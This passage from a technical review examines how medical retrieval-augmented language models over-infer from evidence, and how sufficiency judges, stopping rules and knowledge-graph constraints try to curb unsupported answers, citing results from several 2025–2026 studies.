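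### Whether searching makes models less willing to abstain

The claim that repeated retrieval amplifies over-inference is an inference from the studies below, which measure accuracy, abstention or the timing of a diagnosis. None of them tests the feedback loop directly by counting the unsupported claims in a medical multi-hop answer after each search.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to search makes models answer unanswerable questions. Half of its 1,188 mostly general-domain questions were answerable. The rest asked about unknown facts, assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out essential information. Nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answered the questions both without search and with up to ten Wikipedia searches.

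Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. The reported average rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, so the harm to most models was slight.

Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches o4-mini could make. As the limit rose from 0 to 19, the model's rate of correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving beyond a limit of about seven. This is the closest the study comes to measuring changes across rounds, but the model didn't necessarily use the extra searches. In a separate count, o4-mini averaged only 0.41 searches on the questions it handled correctly.

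In another test, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often at the end of a long conversation if the earlier questions had been answerable. If the earlier questions had all been unanswerable, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. Xie and colleagues call this a snowball effect. Each turn had a different question, so the result suggests that answering earlier questions can make a model more likely to answer later ones. It does not show that a model becomes more committed to one conclusion as it searches.

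The content of the search results made a much larger difference. The researchers used a language model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The six models in this test abstained correctly 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when every document indicated there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

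Some of that contrast probably comes from the questions. A famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise as unsolved, and many pages describe it that way. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of the documents more directly. For each question, they added ten documents to the collection indicating that the question had no answer. Abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search seldom ranked the added documents highly.

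Medical texts have a similar shortage of negative evidence. A page about a drug lists the diseases it treats, but rarely the syndromes in which nobody has tried it. If no one has written that calvoxamide is untested in Halden syndrome, the model can't find this by searching more and has to infer it from the absence of relevant studies. Each further search returns more text about the drug's successes in other diseases.

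### Longer searches and noisier evidence

Each search also adds text that the model must sort through. *S2G-RAG* (2026), which proposes a way to control repeated searches, warns that long, noisy contexts can weaken a model's focus on the evidence and that queries can drift or repeat.

Guo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Static Retrieval*, studied this tradeoff on general-domain multi-hop questions. They added repeated retrieval to three graph-based systems, which find evidence through links between entities or passages. Questions with a bridge entity benefited most. Simple comparison questions gained little and sometimes got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to noise from unnecessary retrieval. Most of the benefit came from the second round, and further rounds added little.

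Repeated retrieval helped mainly by moving useful documents up the rankings. In one system, a single search placed about 95% of the necessary documents in the top 100, but only 74.4% in the top five. Repeated retrieval raised the top-five share to 78.9%. Giving the model many more documents could supply the missing ones, but could also add enough irrelevant text to lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues scored answers by exact match, so their results can't show whether the extra text made models over-infer or just miss the answer.

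### When searching beat ideal evidence

Strong evidence for repeated retrieval comes from chemistry. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,186 questions with one to four hops. Each model answered under three conditions: with no documents, with the exact paragraphs the question was written from, and with a loop of up to five searches. After each search in the loop, the model wrote a partial answer, then either searched again or gave its final answer.

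Average accuracy was 37.2% without documents, 69.1% with the ideal paragraphs and 80.9% with the loop. Every model did better with the loop than with the ideal paragraphs. GPT-4o had the largest gain, from 56.3% to 82.0%.

This is surprising, because the ideal paragraphs already contained everything needed to answer the question. Much of the loop's advantage came from making models write out their reasoning. With the ideal paragraphs, GPT-4o wrote an average of only ten tokens, about enough to name a chemical. When Astaraki and colleagues told it to reason step by step over the same paragraphs, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, which cut the loop's advantage to 3.9 points. For two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the advantage was about 3 points after the same change. The researchers attribute the rest to reading the evidence in stages, with each search aimed at the information still missing.

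The loop also let models change direction. In 47.2% of its second queries, GPT-4o dropped the key entities from its first partial answer. The rate fell in later searches as the model settled on a chain. Astaraki and colleagues interpret the early changes as corrections, but their measure can't distinguish abandoning a bad hypothesis from losing track of a good one.

The loop's failures often resembled the Halden example. The table compares accuracy with and without each problem on questions the model could not answer from memory.

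| Problem | What happened | Accuracy with the problem | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | The searches found nothing on at least one hop | 49.2% | 77.9% |
| Early stopping | The model answered after too few searches, with inadequate evidence | 61.5% | 74.2% (well-timed stops) |
| Distractor latch | The searches settled on a similar but wrong family of chemicals | 30.9% | 84.8% |

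A distractor latch is the closest of these to the feedback loop, because the model keeps retrieving text about the wrong thing. The share of questions affected ranged from 11.1% for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large. The latch may not have caused all the errors behind the large drop in accuracy, since questions with many similar-sounding chemicals are probably harder anyway.

In 87.3% of wrong final answers, the retrieved text had included the right entity or claim, but the model chose another, merged several or gave a vague answer. More searching would not necessarily have fixed these errors.

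Astaraki and colleagues also estimated the share of sentences in the partial answers that had support in at least one retrieved passage, which is the closest they come to measuring over-inference. In some runs, fewer than 40% of the sentences had support even though the searches had found something on at least 80% of the hops. Models still gave the right final answer in 66.7% of these runs. Because models can answer correctly when their partial answers mostly lack support, the loop's higher accuracy is not evidence that it reduces over-inference.

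### Why the results can both be right

Every chemistry question had an answer in the document collection. A query based on a reasonable guess could bring the model closer to that answer, and even a wrong guess might lead it to evidence for the right one. The Halden example has no established treatment to find, so further searches can only return text that resembles an answer.

Xie and colleagues found both effects in the same models. Search improved accuracy when an answer existed and usually reduced abstention when none did. The effect of searching too long also fits this explanation. In the chemistry study, models that kept searching after they had enough evidence were right 73.2% of the time, about as often as those that stopped at a suitable point.

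Whether search is worthwhile depends on the mix of questions and on how much harm an unsupported answer does. With up to ten searches, o4-mini gained 10.7 percentage points on answerable questions and lost 3.1 points on unanswerable ones. If the two kinds are equally common, search is worthwhile unless an unsupported answer does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An unsupported treatment recommendation could easily do that much harm.

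In medicine, too, the retrieved text often can't settle the question, as Rayeed and colleagues found when they looked for exact disease names in texts about drugs. Unlike many of the questions in the over-searching study, these have answers, so searching better sources could still help, though searching the same inadequate ones again would help less.

The chemistry and *i-MedRAG* tests give credit only for right answers, while the over-searching study also gives credit for abstaining, so it can reveal a tendency to answer too readily.

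### Shared documents and shared mistakes

When developers compare several models' answers, agreement is a weaker sign that an answer is trustworthy if all the models have read the same retrieved text. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first without documents and then with a report that a separate system had compiled through repeated searches. Every model received the same report for each question.

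The report generally helped, raising the average share of models that chose the right answer from 74% to 81%. Models also agreed more, with the median share choosing the most popular answer rising from 85% to 97%.

Agreement among the models grew on 95 questions where the most popular answer was right and on 11 where it was wrong. The number of questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed but fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three. On at least one question, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points after they read the report.

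The models' average accuracy rose seven points with the report, but a vote among them did not become more accurate. The most popular answer was right on 153 questions without the report and 149 with it, a difference that could be chance. One likely reason the vote did not improve is that the report mostly helped weaker models on questions that the majority already answered correctly, while on a few others it moved many models towards the same mistake.

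These results show that shared documents can lead models to make the same errors in medical question answering, though this was rare here. They don't show that a model's own searches reinforce its conclusions, because the 34 models did no searching. Farajiamiri and colleagues also scored only the chosen options and did not check whether the report supported them. Still, agreement among models that have read the same report is weaker confirmation than agreement among models that have searched separately, just as three passages about one trial are weaker evidence than three trials.

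### Stopping before the evidence is in

A system that searches repeatedly also has to decide when to stop. If it stops too early, the model may over-infer from what it has found so far. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, studied this decision using 1,050 published medical cases. A model saw ten possible diagnoses and then received the patient's findings one at a time, in a fixed order. After each finding, it could wait or give a final diagnosis. Because the models did not search for the findings themselves, the study tests medical reasoning as evidence accumulates but does not test retrieval.

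Three other models had marked the earliest finding at which the evidence ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases where all three agreed. On average, this point came at about finding 21 of 26. The researchers call answering before that point or waiting after it "evidence-value misalignment."

All nine models tested, from 2025 and 2026, often got the timing wrong. The share of cases in which a model answered too early ranged from 15.8% for Kimi-K2.5 to 99.1% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.8-27B answered early in 384 cases and was right in 47.1% of them, even though the evidence still allowed at least one other diagnosis. The instructions told the models to wait until only one diagnosis remained, although acting on a probable diagnosis can be reasonable in a clinic.

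When the researchers let seven of the models reason at length before each reply, the rate of early answers rose to between 94.1% and 99.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and the accuracy of the diagnoses it gave fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Step-by-step reasoning helped models in the chemistry study that had complete evidence, but when evidence is incomplete, it may help a model build a convincing case for a premature answer.

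Many of the wrong early answers were avoidable. Feng and colleagues showed each model the findings from those cases up to the point where they became sufficient for a diagnosis. The models then gave the right diagnosis the highest probability in 49.2% to 78.4% of the cases, depending on the model.

The researchers next reran every case in which a model had answered too soon, using an intervention called Natural Gate. If the model tried to give a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient, the system ignored the attempt and supplied the next finding. Once the evidence was sufficient, the model could answer or keep waiting as before. The table shows four of the nine models.

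| Model | Cases with an early answer | Right originally | Right with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47.1% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37.2% | 69.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 45.5% | 77.0% |

Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points across all nine models, while 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases went from right to wrong or unanswered. The gate depends on knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. A real system would have to estimate this, for example with a separate sufficiency judge.

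A search system usually keeps its tentative conclusion and uses it to decide what to look for next, but neither experiment tests this whole feedback loop. Feng and colleagues left out the earlier wrong diagnosis when they showed the models more findings, and the gate removed blocked answers from the conversation. The models might have recovered less often if they could still see their earlier answers.

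### Misleading evidence that lingers

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues tested whether misleading text still influences a model after better evidence arrives. In 318 cases, they inserted an early finding that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, in weak and strong versions. For example, in a case of fungal infection of the middle ear, they added a test result that suggested ordinary fluid behind the eardrum. The later laboratory result still identified the fungus.

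After the models had read all the evidence, the probability of the wrong diagnosis was still 4.4 to 12.5 percentage points higher with the strong version of the inserted finding than with the weak one. When the models could stop at any point, the strong version reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points. A misleading passage from an early search could plausibly have a similar effect, although the researchers inserted these findings and the models did not search for them.

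Reordering the findings that came before the sufficient point, without changing their content, altered the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. In iterative retrieval, the model's queries determine the order in which it reads the evidence, so an early guess could affect the answer even if the system eventually retrieves everything it needs.

### Separating the guess from the decision to answer

Feng and colleagues also built a system that does not need to know the sufficient point in advance. They call it EVD-Harness, and it works as follows:

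1. After each new finding, the system retrieves notes on how to tell the candidate diagnoses apart. The researchers compiled these notes from other published cases.
2. The model either waits or proposes a diagnosis.
3. If it proposes one, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate context. It must explain which findings favour that diagnosis over the others, identify any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the patient's record.
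4. A program checks that the quotations match the record word for word.
5. The system gives the diagnosis only if the review accepts it and the quotations pass. Otherwise it waits for the next finding.

The system raised accuracy over all cases by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points across five models. For Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 75.6% as the share of cases with an early answer fell from 50.2% to 14.9%. The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.8, came from a drop in cases where the model gave no diagnosis, which counted as errors. These fell from 59.8% to 8.4% of cases, while early answers hardly changed, falling from 11.3% to 10.9%.

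The researchers removed the parts one at a time on 200 cases to see which mattered. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.0 points without the separate review and by 9.0 to 14.5 points without the notes on distinguishing similar diseases. Those notes direct the model to findings that would separate one diagnosis from another. Similarly, a query about whether the Halden variants strengthen or weaken the channel would have tested the case for calvoxamide.

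## Checking whether the evidence is sufficient before answering

A working system doesn't have Natural Gate's advance information about when the evidence is sufficient, so it usually uses a language model to check whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. If a fact is missing, the system can search for it instead of guessing.

### The common loop

Most systems of this kind follow the same five steps, with variations:

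1. The system retrieves passages for the question. Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, add a step before the search, in which a model lists the question's clinical task, medical entities and constraints, such as pregnancy or the length of a hospital stay.
2. A judge decides whether the passages are sufficient. The judge is usually a language model, but Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, combine scores from a small classifier. Seo, Cho and Kim (2026), in *MedJudgeRAG*, have a model judge the evidence for each answer option separately.
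3. If the passages fall short, the judge describes the gap. In *S2G-RAG*, it fills in a short form that names an entity and the fact missing about it.
4. The system turns the gap into a new query, searches again and returns to step 2. Zhang, Liu and Murai (2026), in *PubMed Reasoner*, move this step forward, so that a model improves the query before the system reads the articles closely.
5. The loop ends when the judge finds the evidence sufficient or the system reaches its search limit. At the limit, the system can abstain, but Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, have it answer from parametric knowledge.

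If a user asks what treats Halden syndrome, the judge should label the two passages insufficient. It could list the missing evidence as "whether KVX3 variants strengthen or weaken the channel" or "any report of calvoxamide in these children". If further searches for that evidence return nothing useful, the system should abstain.

A model can still over-infer when the judge is correct. A judge that sees only the question and the passages can't check the answer, so it can't stop the model from adding an unsupported claim to a supported one.

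The table includes *MedHopper*, whose steps served as the model for the Halden example.

| System | Medical | Multi-hop | Repeated retrieval | Accuracy, and what it was compared with | What the researchers measured about support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTrust-RAG | Yes | Some questions | Yes | 72.6%, against 70.2% for the best other retrieval method (Qwen3-8B, three exam sets) | Statements that the cited passages don't establish |
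| SURE-RAG | No | Yes | No | Does not write answers | Answers let through on insufficient evidence |
| S2G-RAG | No | Yes | Yes | 43.3%, against 32.7% for an earlier iterative system (Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA) | Nothing about the answers |
| SEMA-RAG | Yes | Some questions | Yes | 79.7%, against 71.5% for *i-MedRAG* (DeepSeek-V3.1, five question sets) | Nothing |
| PubMed Reasoner | Yes | Not selected for it | Yes, before close reading | 78.3%, against 75.2% without retrieval (GPT-4o, PubMedQA) | Answers with at least one checked citation |
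| MedJudgeRAG | Yes | Some questions | No | 66.9%, against 60.6% without retrieval (Llama 3 8B, MedQA) | Nothing |
| MedHopper | Yes | Yes | Yes | 55%, against 43% for its predecessor (MedHopQA) | Nothing |

The accuracy gains aren't comparable because the baselines range from a model without documents to another iterative system. Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean fewer unsupported claims, since a system can become more accurate by guessing better. The models that wrote the answers date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

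### Training a verifier on bad reasoning

MedTrust-RAG first retrieves 32 passages from research abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia. A verifier model then either writes out reasoning in which every statement cites a passage, or reports that the evidence is insufficient and describes what is missing. If the verifier writes reasoning, a second model uses that reasoning to choose an answer. If it reports a gap, the system adds the description of the gap to the query and searches again, with a limit of three rounds.

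After the last failed round, the system answers from parametric knowledge, so it always gives an answer even when the verifier abstains. Users can't distinguish such an answer from one that passed verification unless the system discloses that it used parametric knowledge.

Ning and colleagues trained the verifier by direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. To make the preferred responses, GPT-4 wrote reasoning from retrieved passages, and the researchers kept it if another model could use it to reach the right exam answer. They also kept GPT-4's statements that the evidence was insufficient. The rejected responses came in four kinds:

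- **Faulty reasoning** contains statements that the passages don't establish.
- **Missing answers** are reasoning that causes the answering model to get a question wrong that it could answer from memory.
- **Over-refusals** report insufficient evidence when the passages do support an answer.
- **Misattributions** attach reasoning to passages on a similar subject that don't support it.

For a preferred response *g* and a rejected response *b*, the training minimises:

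loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*g*) ÷ π₀(*g*)) − log(π(*b*) ÷ π₀(*b*))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does.

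This training targets over-inference more directly than a reward for right answers would, because faulty reasoning is by definition reasoning the passages don't support. The preferred examples are weaker because GPT-4's reasoning had to lead to the right answer but could still overstate its sources, as in the lovastatin example.

Training the verifier improved accuracy more than repeated retrieval did. With Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, the full system scored 62.3%. It scored 60.8% without repeated retrieval, 58.5% without the trained verifier and 57.2% without either. Training also made the larger difference on the other two question sets and with Qwen3-8B.

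Ning and colleagues also measured how often the reasoning lacked support, and found that the rate of faulty reasoning on MedQA fell from 57.9% to 43.0% after the preference training. This is the closest any of these systems comes to a measured reduction in medical over-inference, but its size is uncertain. The same entailment model, a program that decides whether one text follows from another, both selected the faulty examples for training and scored the trained verifier. The verifier may therefore have partly learned to write statements that this program classifies as supported. The remaining 43.0% is equally uncertain, since the program may classify sound medical statements as unsupported when their wording differs from the passages.

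The over-refusal rate on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, fell from 63.3% to 49.1%. After three refusals, MedTrust-RAG answers from memory, so an overcautious verifier can cause it to set aside good evidence. Over-refusal would be fairly safe in a system that abstained instead.

### Combining scores from several passages

SURE-RAG checks a proposed answer and decides whether to release it, without searching again. For each claim-passage pair, a small classifier estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.

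The difficulty is how to combine these estimates. If the system uses only the highest support score, one convincing passage can hide a missing hop. If it averages the scores, several irrelevant passages can drown out one that refutes the claim. Qiu and colleagues instead summarise all the scores in a set of features, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation, how much of the answer has support, and how far the passages disagree. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) converts these into probabilities that the answer is supported, refuted or without sufficient evidence. The system then calculates:

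*s* = P(supported) − β × *u*

The penalty *u* combines several signs of uncertainty, such as parts of the answer that no passage covers and conflict between passages, and β sets its weight. The system releases the answer only if "supported" is the most probable label and *s* reaches a threshold τ. Suppose P(supported) is 0.75, *u* is 0.4 and β is 0.5. Then *s* = 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. If τ is 0.6, the system abstains even though "supported" is the most probable label.

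The researchers tested this on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. Some examples had all the necessary facts. In others, they removed a fact, substituted related passages that lacked the needed link, or changed the answer so that the passages refuted it. They scored each method by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and averages the results. A perfect score is 1. SURE-RAG scored 0.895, compared with 0.652 for averaging the passage scores. A classifier that read all the passages at once scored 0.889, so SURE-RAG's main advantage is that people can inspect the features behind its decisions.

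Qiu and colleagues also measured how often SURE-RAG answered without sufficient evidence. When it answered the 30% of examples with the highest scores, 16.4% of those answers lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 25.9% when it averaged the passage scores. The share rose to 36.0% when SURE-RAG answered half the examples and 54.6% when it answered 70%. At both of these higher rates, supported answers made up about 32% of all examples (0.5 × 0.640 and 0.7 × 0.454), which suggests that few other examples had sufficient evidence and that much of the rise was unavoidable.

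Some of SURE-RAG's success may come from how the researchers built the test. The most useful feature was uncertainty in the retrieval scores, which came from how they constructed the examples. Removing it lowered macro-F1 from 0.895 to 0.837, while removing the features for conflict, disagreement or coverage made little difference. A method that used only word overlap scored 0.610.

SURE-RAG scores each passage separately, which poses a further problem for medical questions. In the HotpotQA examples, the answer follows once every supporting fact is present. But the two Halden passages could each appear to support calvoxamide as a treatment, and SURE-RAG has no feature that represents the missing premise needed to connect them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that more complex multi-hop questions may require reasoning across passages.

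### What the judge reads

The judges in S2G-RAG, SEMA-RAG and PubMed Reasoner all decide whether to continue, but they read different things.

| System | What the judge reads | What it outputs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2G-RAG | The question and sentences copied from the retrieved documents | Sufficient or not, and the missing facts in a fixed format | 4 searches |
| SEMA-RAG | The list of clinical details, the latest queries and the evidence so far | Sufficient or not, a description of the gap and up to three new queries | 2 rounds |
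| PubMed Reasoner | The question and findings extracted from articles, in batches of five | Sufficient or not, with a reason | 20 articles |

S2G-RAG keeps the evidence in its original wording, which avoids notes that overstate their sources. A model selects useful sentences by number, and a program copies them into the record. The judge, a model with 3 billion parameters, learned from verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, and its instructions require it to ignore any facts from its training. Describing gaps in a fixed format worked slightly better than describing them in free text, with exact-match scores of 43.3% and 41.5% on HotpotQA. Without the judge, the score fell to 27.5%.

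One question given to SEMA-RAG was about a stroke patient who developed pneumonia on his seventh day in hospital. The first search returned passages on pneumonia after a stroke, but its judge detected that they didn't distinguish between causes by length of stay. A second search found that *Staphylococcus aureus* is a common cause of pneumonia that begins late in a hospital stay, which led to the right option. With DeepSeek-V3.1, accuracy on MedQA was 89.95% when the system could search again if the judge found gaps, and 83.58% with a single round of retrieval.

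The same design failed on a question about septic shock. The retrieved evidence showed that the bacterium was Gram-negative, a broad class that ruled out only two of the four options. The judge rated this evidence sufficient, and the system chose the wrong one of the two Gram-negative options. *CLADE* measures this kind of error. Huang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that evidence should support one option and exclude the other plausible ones. SEMA-RAG's judge would probably need more information to apply that rule, because it receives the list of clinical details instead of the original question, and that list does not necessarily include the answer options.

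SEMA-RAG's final instructions also conflict with its earlier, more cautious ones. One prompt instructs the model to write an evidence report that uses no outside knowledge and states any uncertainty. The next instructs it to use medical knowledge if the report is weak, choose exactly one option and output nothing else. A user who sees only the chosen letter won't know about any uncertainty stated in the report.

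PubMed Reasoner uses a judge that can stop the reading once there is enough evidence, but can't start another search. A model first writes a query using PubMed's official subject headings. It then checks the titles and abstracts that the query returns, and revises the terms if they miss part of the question, bring in irrelevant articles or overlap. The system reads the articles and extracts findings only after these revisions. With GPT-4o, the system's own judge found the evidence sufficient within the first five articles for 65.8% of PubMedQA questions.

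On PubMedQA, 54.1% of the system's errors came from questions for which the search returned no articles, often because the revised query had become too specific. These were the clearest cases for abstaining, but the answering prompt allows the model to supplement the sources from its own knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues report in PubMed Reasoner that, with Gemini models, revising the query raised the share of answers with at least one checked citation from 64.5% to 82.6%. An answer counts if it cites a single finding that passed the system's checks, whatever else it claims, so the increase may not mean fewer unsupported claims.

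For the other measure, an LLM judge scored how well evidence supported each answer on a scale of 1 to 5. Filtering the extracted findings for relevance left accuracy almost unchanged and lowered this score slightly, from 3.55 to 3.43. The judge's prompt contained the question and the two answers it was comparing but not the retrieved articles, so the judge could assess whether an answer sounded well supported but couldn't check its claims against the sources.

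### A verdict for each option

The septic shock error might have been avoidable with MedJudgeRAG's approach, which judges the evidence for each option. After a single search that returns five documents, the model gives every option one of three verdicts:

- **Supported** means that the documents provide evidence that the option is the right answer.
- **Contradicted** means that they provide evidence against it.
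- **Insufficient** means that they don't settle the matter either way.

Separating "contradicted" from "insufficient" guards against treating a lack of evidence as refutation. If no document is relevant to an option, the instructions require the verdict "insufficient", regardless of what the model knows about medicine. The model must also cite the documents and describe the evidence before it gives the verdict.

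The verdicts then determine how the model answers. If any option has support, the model answers from the documents alone. If none has support but the documents contradict at least one, the model rules out the contradicted options and uses medical knowledge to choose among the rest. If every verdict is "insufficient", it answers from medical knowledge.

This fallback matters because the system can give an unsupported answer even when the model judges the evidence correctly. Suppose a question asks which of four drugs treats Halden syndrome, and the options include calvoxamide and drug B. One passage reports that drug B makes the children's seizures worse, and no passage addresses the other three drugs as treatments for the syndrome. This evidence supports rejecting drug B, but not choosing among the others. If the model then chooses calvoxamide from memory, the citation about drug B can make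 the whole answer look sourced.

MedJudgeRAG labels each answer "grounded", "elimination" or "parametric" (from the model's memory). An answer from memory need not be an over-inference if the user sees and understands that label, but the user loses this safeguard when an application displays only the chosen option. The reported accuracy combines all three types of answer, so a correct guess counts the same as an answer that the documents establish.

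MedJudgeRAG stopped the retrieved documents from lowering accuracy. Llama 3 8B scored 60.6% on MedQA without documents, 49.9% when it simply received them, and 66.9% with MedJudgeRAG. Some of the gain may come from additional training, because Seo and colleagues trained their model on about 3,200 worked examples written by GPT-5.1, while the two baselines used the original model. They kept an example only if its final answer matched the exam key and it passed other checks on format and consistency.

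The trained models chose a route consistent with their verdicts, as the rules require, more than 99.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right, since a model that wrongly marks calvoxamide as "supported" and then answers "calvoxamide" has also followed the rules.

### Checking the bridge entity

*MedHopper* runs its checks earlier, between hops. It allows at most three hops, validates each intermediate entity before using it in a search, and can repair a query up to three times.

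The full system had an exact-match score of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for its predecessor. A version with a single search scored 0.50, so the multi-hop procedure accounts for 5 points of the 12-point gain and other changes for the remaining 7. The single-search version lacks both the later hops and their checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 5-point gain came from validating entities and how much from searching again.

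Validation that rejects empty replies and category words would catch "a gene" as a bridge entity, but not the name of the wrong gene. To catch that error, a system would have to check that the retrieved passage links the named gene to the syndrome. Even then, the link between the syndrome and the drug would still be an inference.

### Can a language model judge sufficiency?

The judge in these systems may over-infer in the same way as the model it is checking, as the judges of medical claims described earlier sometimes did. If the judge infers that a drug that targets the channel must treat the syndrome, it will rate the Halden passages as sufficient, and the answering model will then make the same inference. The risk seems greatest in a system such as SEMA-RAG, where a single model performs every role.

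Studies so far suggest that LLM judges of sufficiency are useful, but that their accuracy depends heavily on the task. In the general-domain study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels usually matched human ones. GPT-4o did less well on 438 of the SURE-RAG examples, with a macro-F1 of 0.728, and SURE-RAG's much smaller trained classifiers outperformed it.

The order reversed on HaluBench, which tests how well a judge detects answers that contain errors relative to their source text. GPT-4o scored 0.739 and SURE-RAG scored 0.334. SURE-RAG had learned to recognise gaps its developers had created, but this didn't transfer to longer, more natural answers. People building a medical system therefore can't rely on a judge's score from another field or kind of test.

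On HotpotQA, S2G-RAG's judge wrongly declared the evidence insufficient in 31.60% of cases and wrongly declared it sufficient, which is the riskier error, in 6.44%. Evidence counted as sufficient whenever the system had retrieved all the right articles, but the judge read only selected sentences from them, so some of its apparent overcaution may have been correct.

The papers on MedTrust-RAG, SEMA-RAG, PubMed Reasoner and MedJudgeRAG don't compare the judges' verdicts with those of medical experts. The systems' accuracy gains are indirect evidence that the judges help, because a judge that stopped searches at random would be unlikely to direct them well. But a judge could improve accuracy by requesting better evidence and still approve many answers that claim more than that evidence supports.

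The loop also makes wrongly judging the evidence sufficient a more serious error than wrongly finding a gap, because it ends the search, while a wrongly identified gap usually just leads to another search. If the evidence never becomes sufficient, each further round gives the judge another chance to approve it by mistake. If its errors are independent, a judge that wrongly approves insufficient evidence one time in ten would do so for about a third of unanswerable questions within four rounds (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge that correctly rejects some evidence is likely to reject similar evidence in the next round. Still, the judge's error rate on single decisions can be lower than the rate at which the whole system answers without enough evidence.

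This is a reason to make the judge strict, but that helps only if the system acts on the judge's verdict. *S2G-RAG* was asked which national historic district lies near a village in the town of Philipstown, New York. It found villages in the town but never retrieved the article on the right district. The judge correctly marked the evidence insufficient every time. When the system reached its search limit, it answered anyway, naming a different historic district retrieved in the last round.

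## Restricting and training the reasoning steps

A sufficiency check affects when a model answers, not how it gets from the evidence to its answer. Some researchers try to control that inference directly, either by steering the model with the links in a knowledge graph or by rewarding sound steps as well as right answers during training.

### What a typed link rules out

Each link in a knowledge graph has a direction as well as a type. The two Halden passages would yield these links:

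KVX3 → associated with → Halden syndrome

calvoxamide → blocks → KVX3 channel

In prose, a model can turn "acts on a channel linked to the syndrome" into "treats the syndrome" by changing a few words. In the graph, that conclusion requires a "treats" link between the drug and the syndrome, and a program can confirm that there isn't one. A system that asserted only recorded links would abstain when asked what treats Halden syndrome. The systems below are less strict, partly because medical graphs lack many true links.

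### Reasoning inside a region

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, confine the model to a small part of the graph that they call a region. Their system works as follows:

1. A model assigns the question to one of five areas, such as drugs and therapy, and splits it into up to three sub-questions.
2. For each sub-question, the system identifies the medical entities, adds their synonyms and collects the graph links that involve them.
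3. It ranks these links and keeps the best 15 as the region.
4. If the region has enough links, the model answers from those alone. If it has only a few, the model may propose missing ones. If it has none, the model answers from parametric knowledge and states that the graph had no evidence.
5. A second model, the Reviewer, accepts or rejects each proposed link. The first model can revise a rejected link and resubmit it, for up to two rounds.

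The ranking in step 3 uses this formula:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the sub-question × relation weight − 0.3 × similarity to the closest link already chosen

The relation weight depends on the area of the question. Suppose two links both have a similarity of 0.8 to the sub-question and 0.5 to a link already in the region. With relation weights of 1.2 and 0.5, they score 0.52 and 0.13, so the type of relation can determine which link the model receives.

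The system is most likely to over-infer in step 4. A proposed link must join two entities from the region and use a relation type that the graph recognises. "Calvoxamide treats Halden syndrome" could meet both conditions, and then only the Reviewer could reject it.

The baseline for ReGraM was KGARevion, which has a model write out links and then checks them against a knowledge graph. Both systems used Llama-3.1-8B and the PrimeKG knowledge graph. Across seven medical question sets, ReGraM raised average multiple-choice accuracy from 46.2% to 54.2% and short-answer accuracy from 31.5% to 36.0%. On PubMedQA, where the graph had little relevant evidence, short-answer accuracy fell from 53.5% to 44.7%.

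The paper also reports a 42.9% reduction in hallucination, but this is the relative fall in an inconsistency score that a language model assigned to the answers. On MedHallu, a separate hallucination test, the rate fell only from 90% to 89%, although accuracy rose from 10% to 43.5%. When the right answer was "none of the above", ReGraM answered 19.7% of questions correctly, slightly below the baseline's 22%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the region makes the model more likely to pick the most plausible answer within that region when it should abstain.

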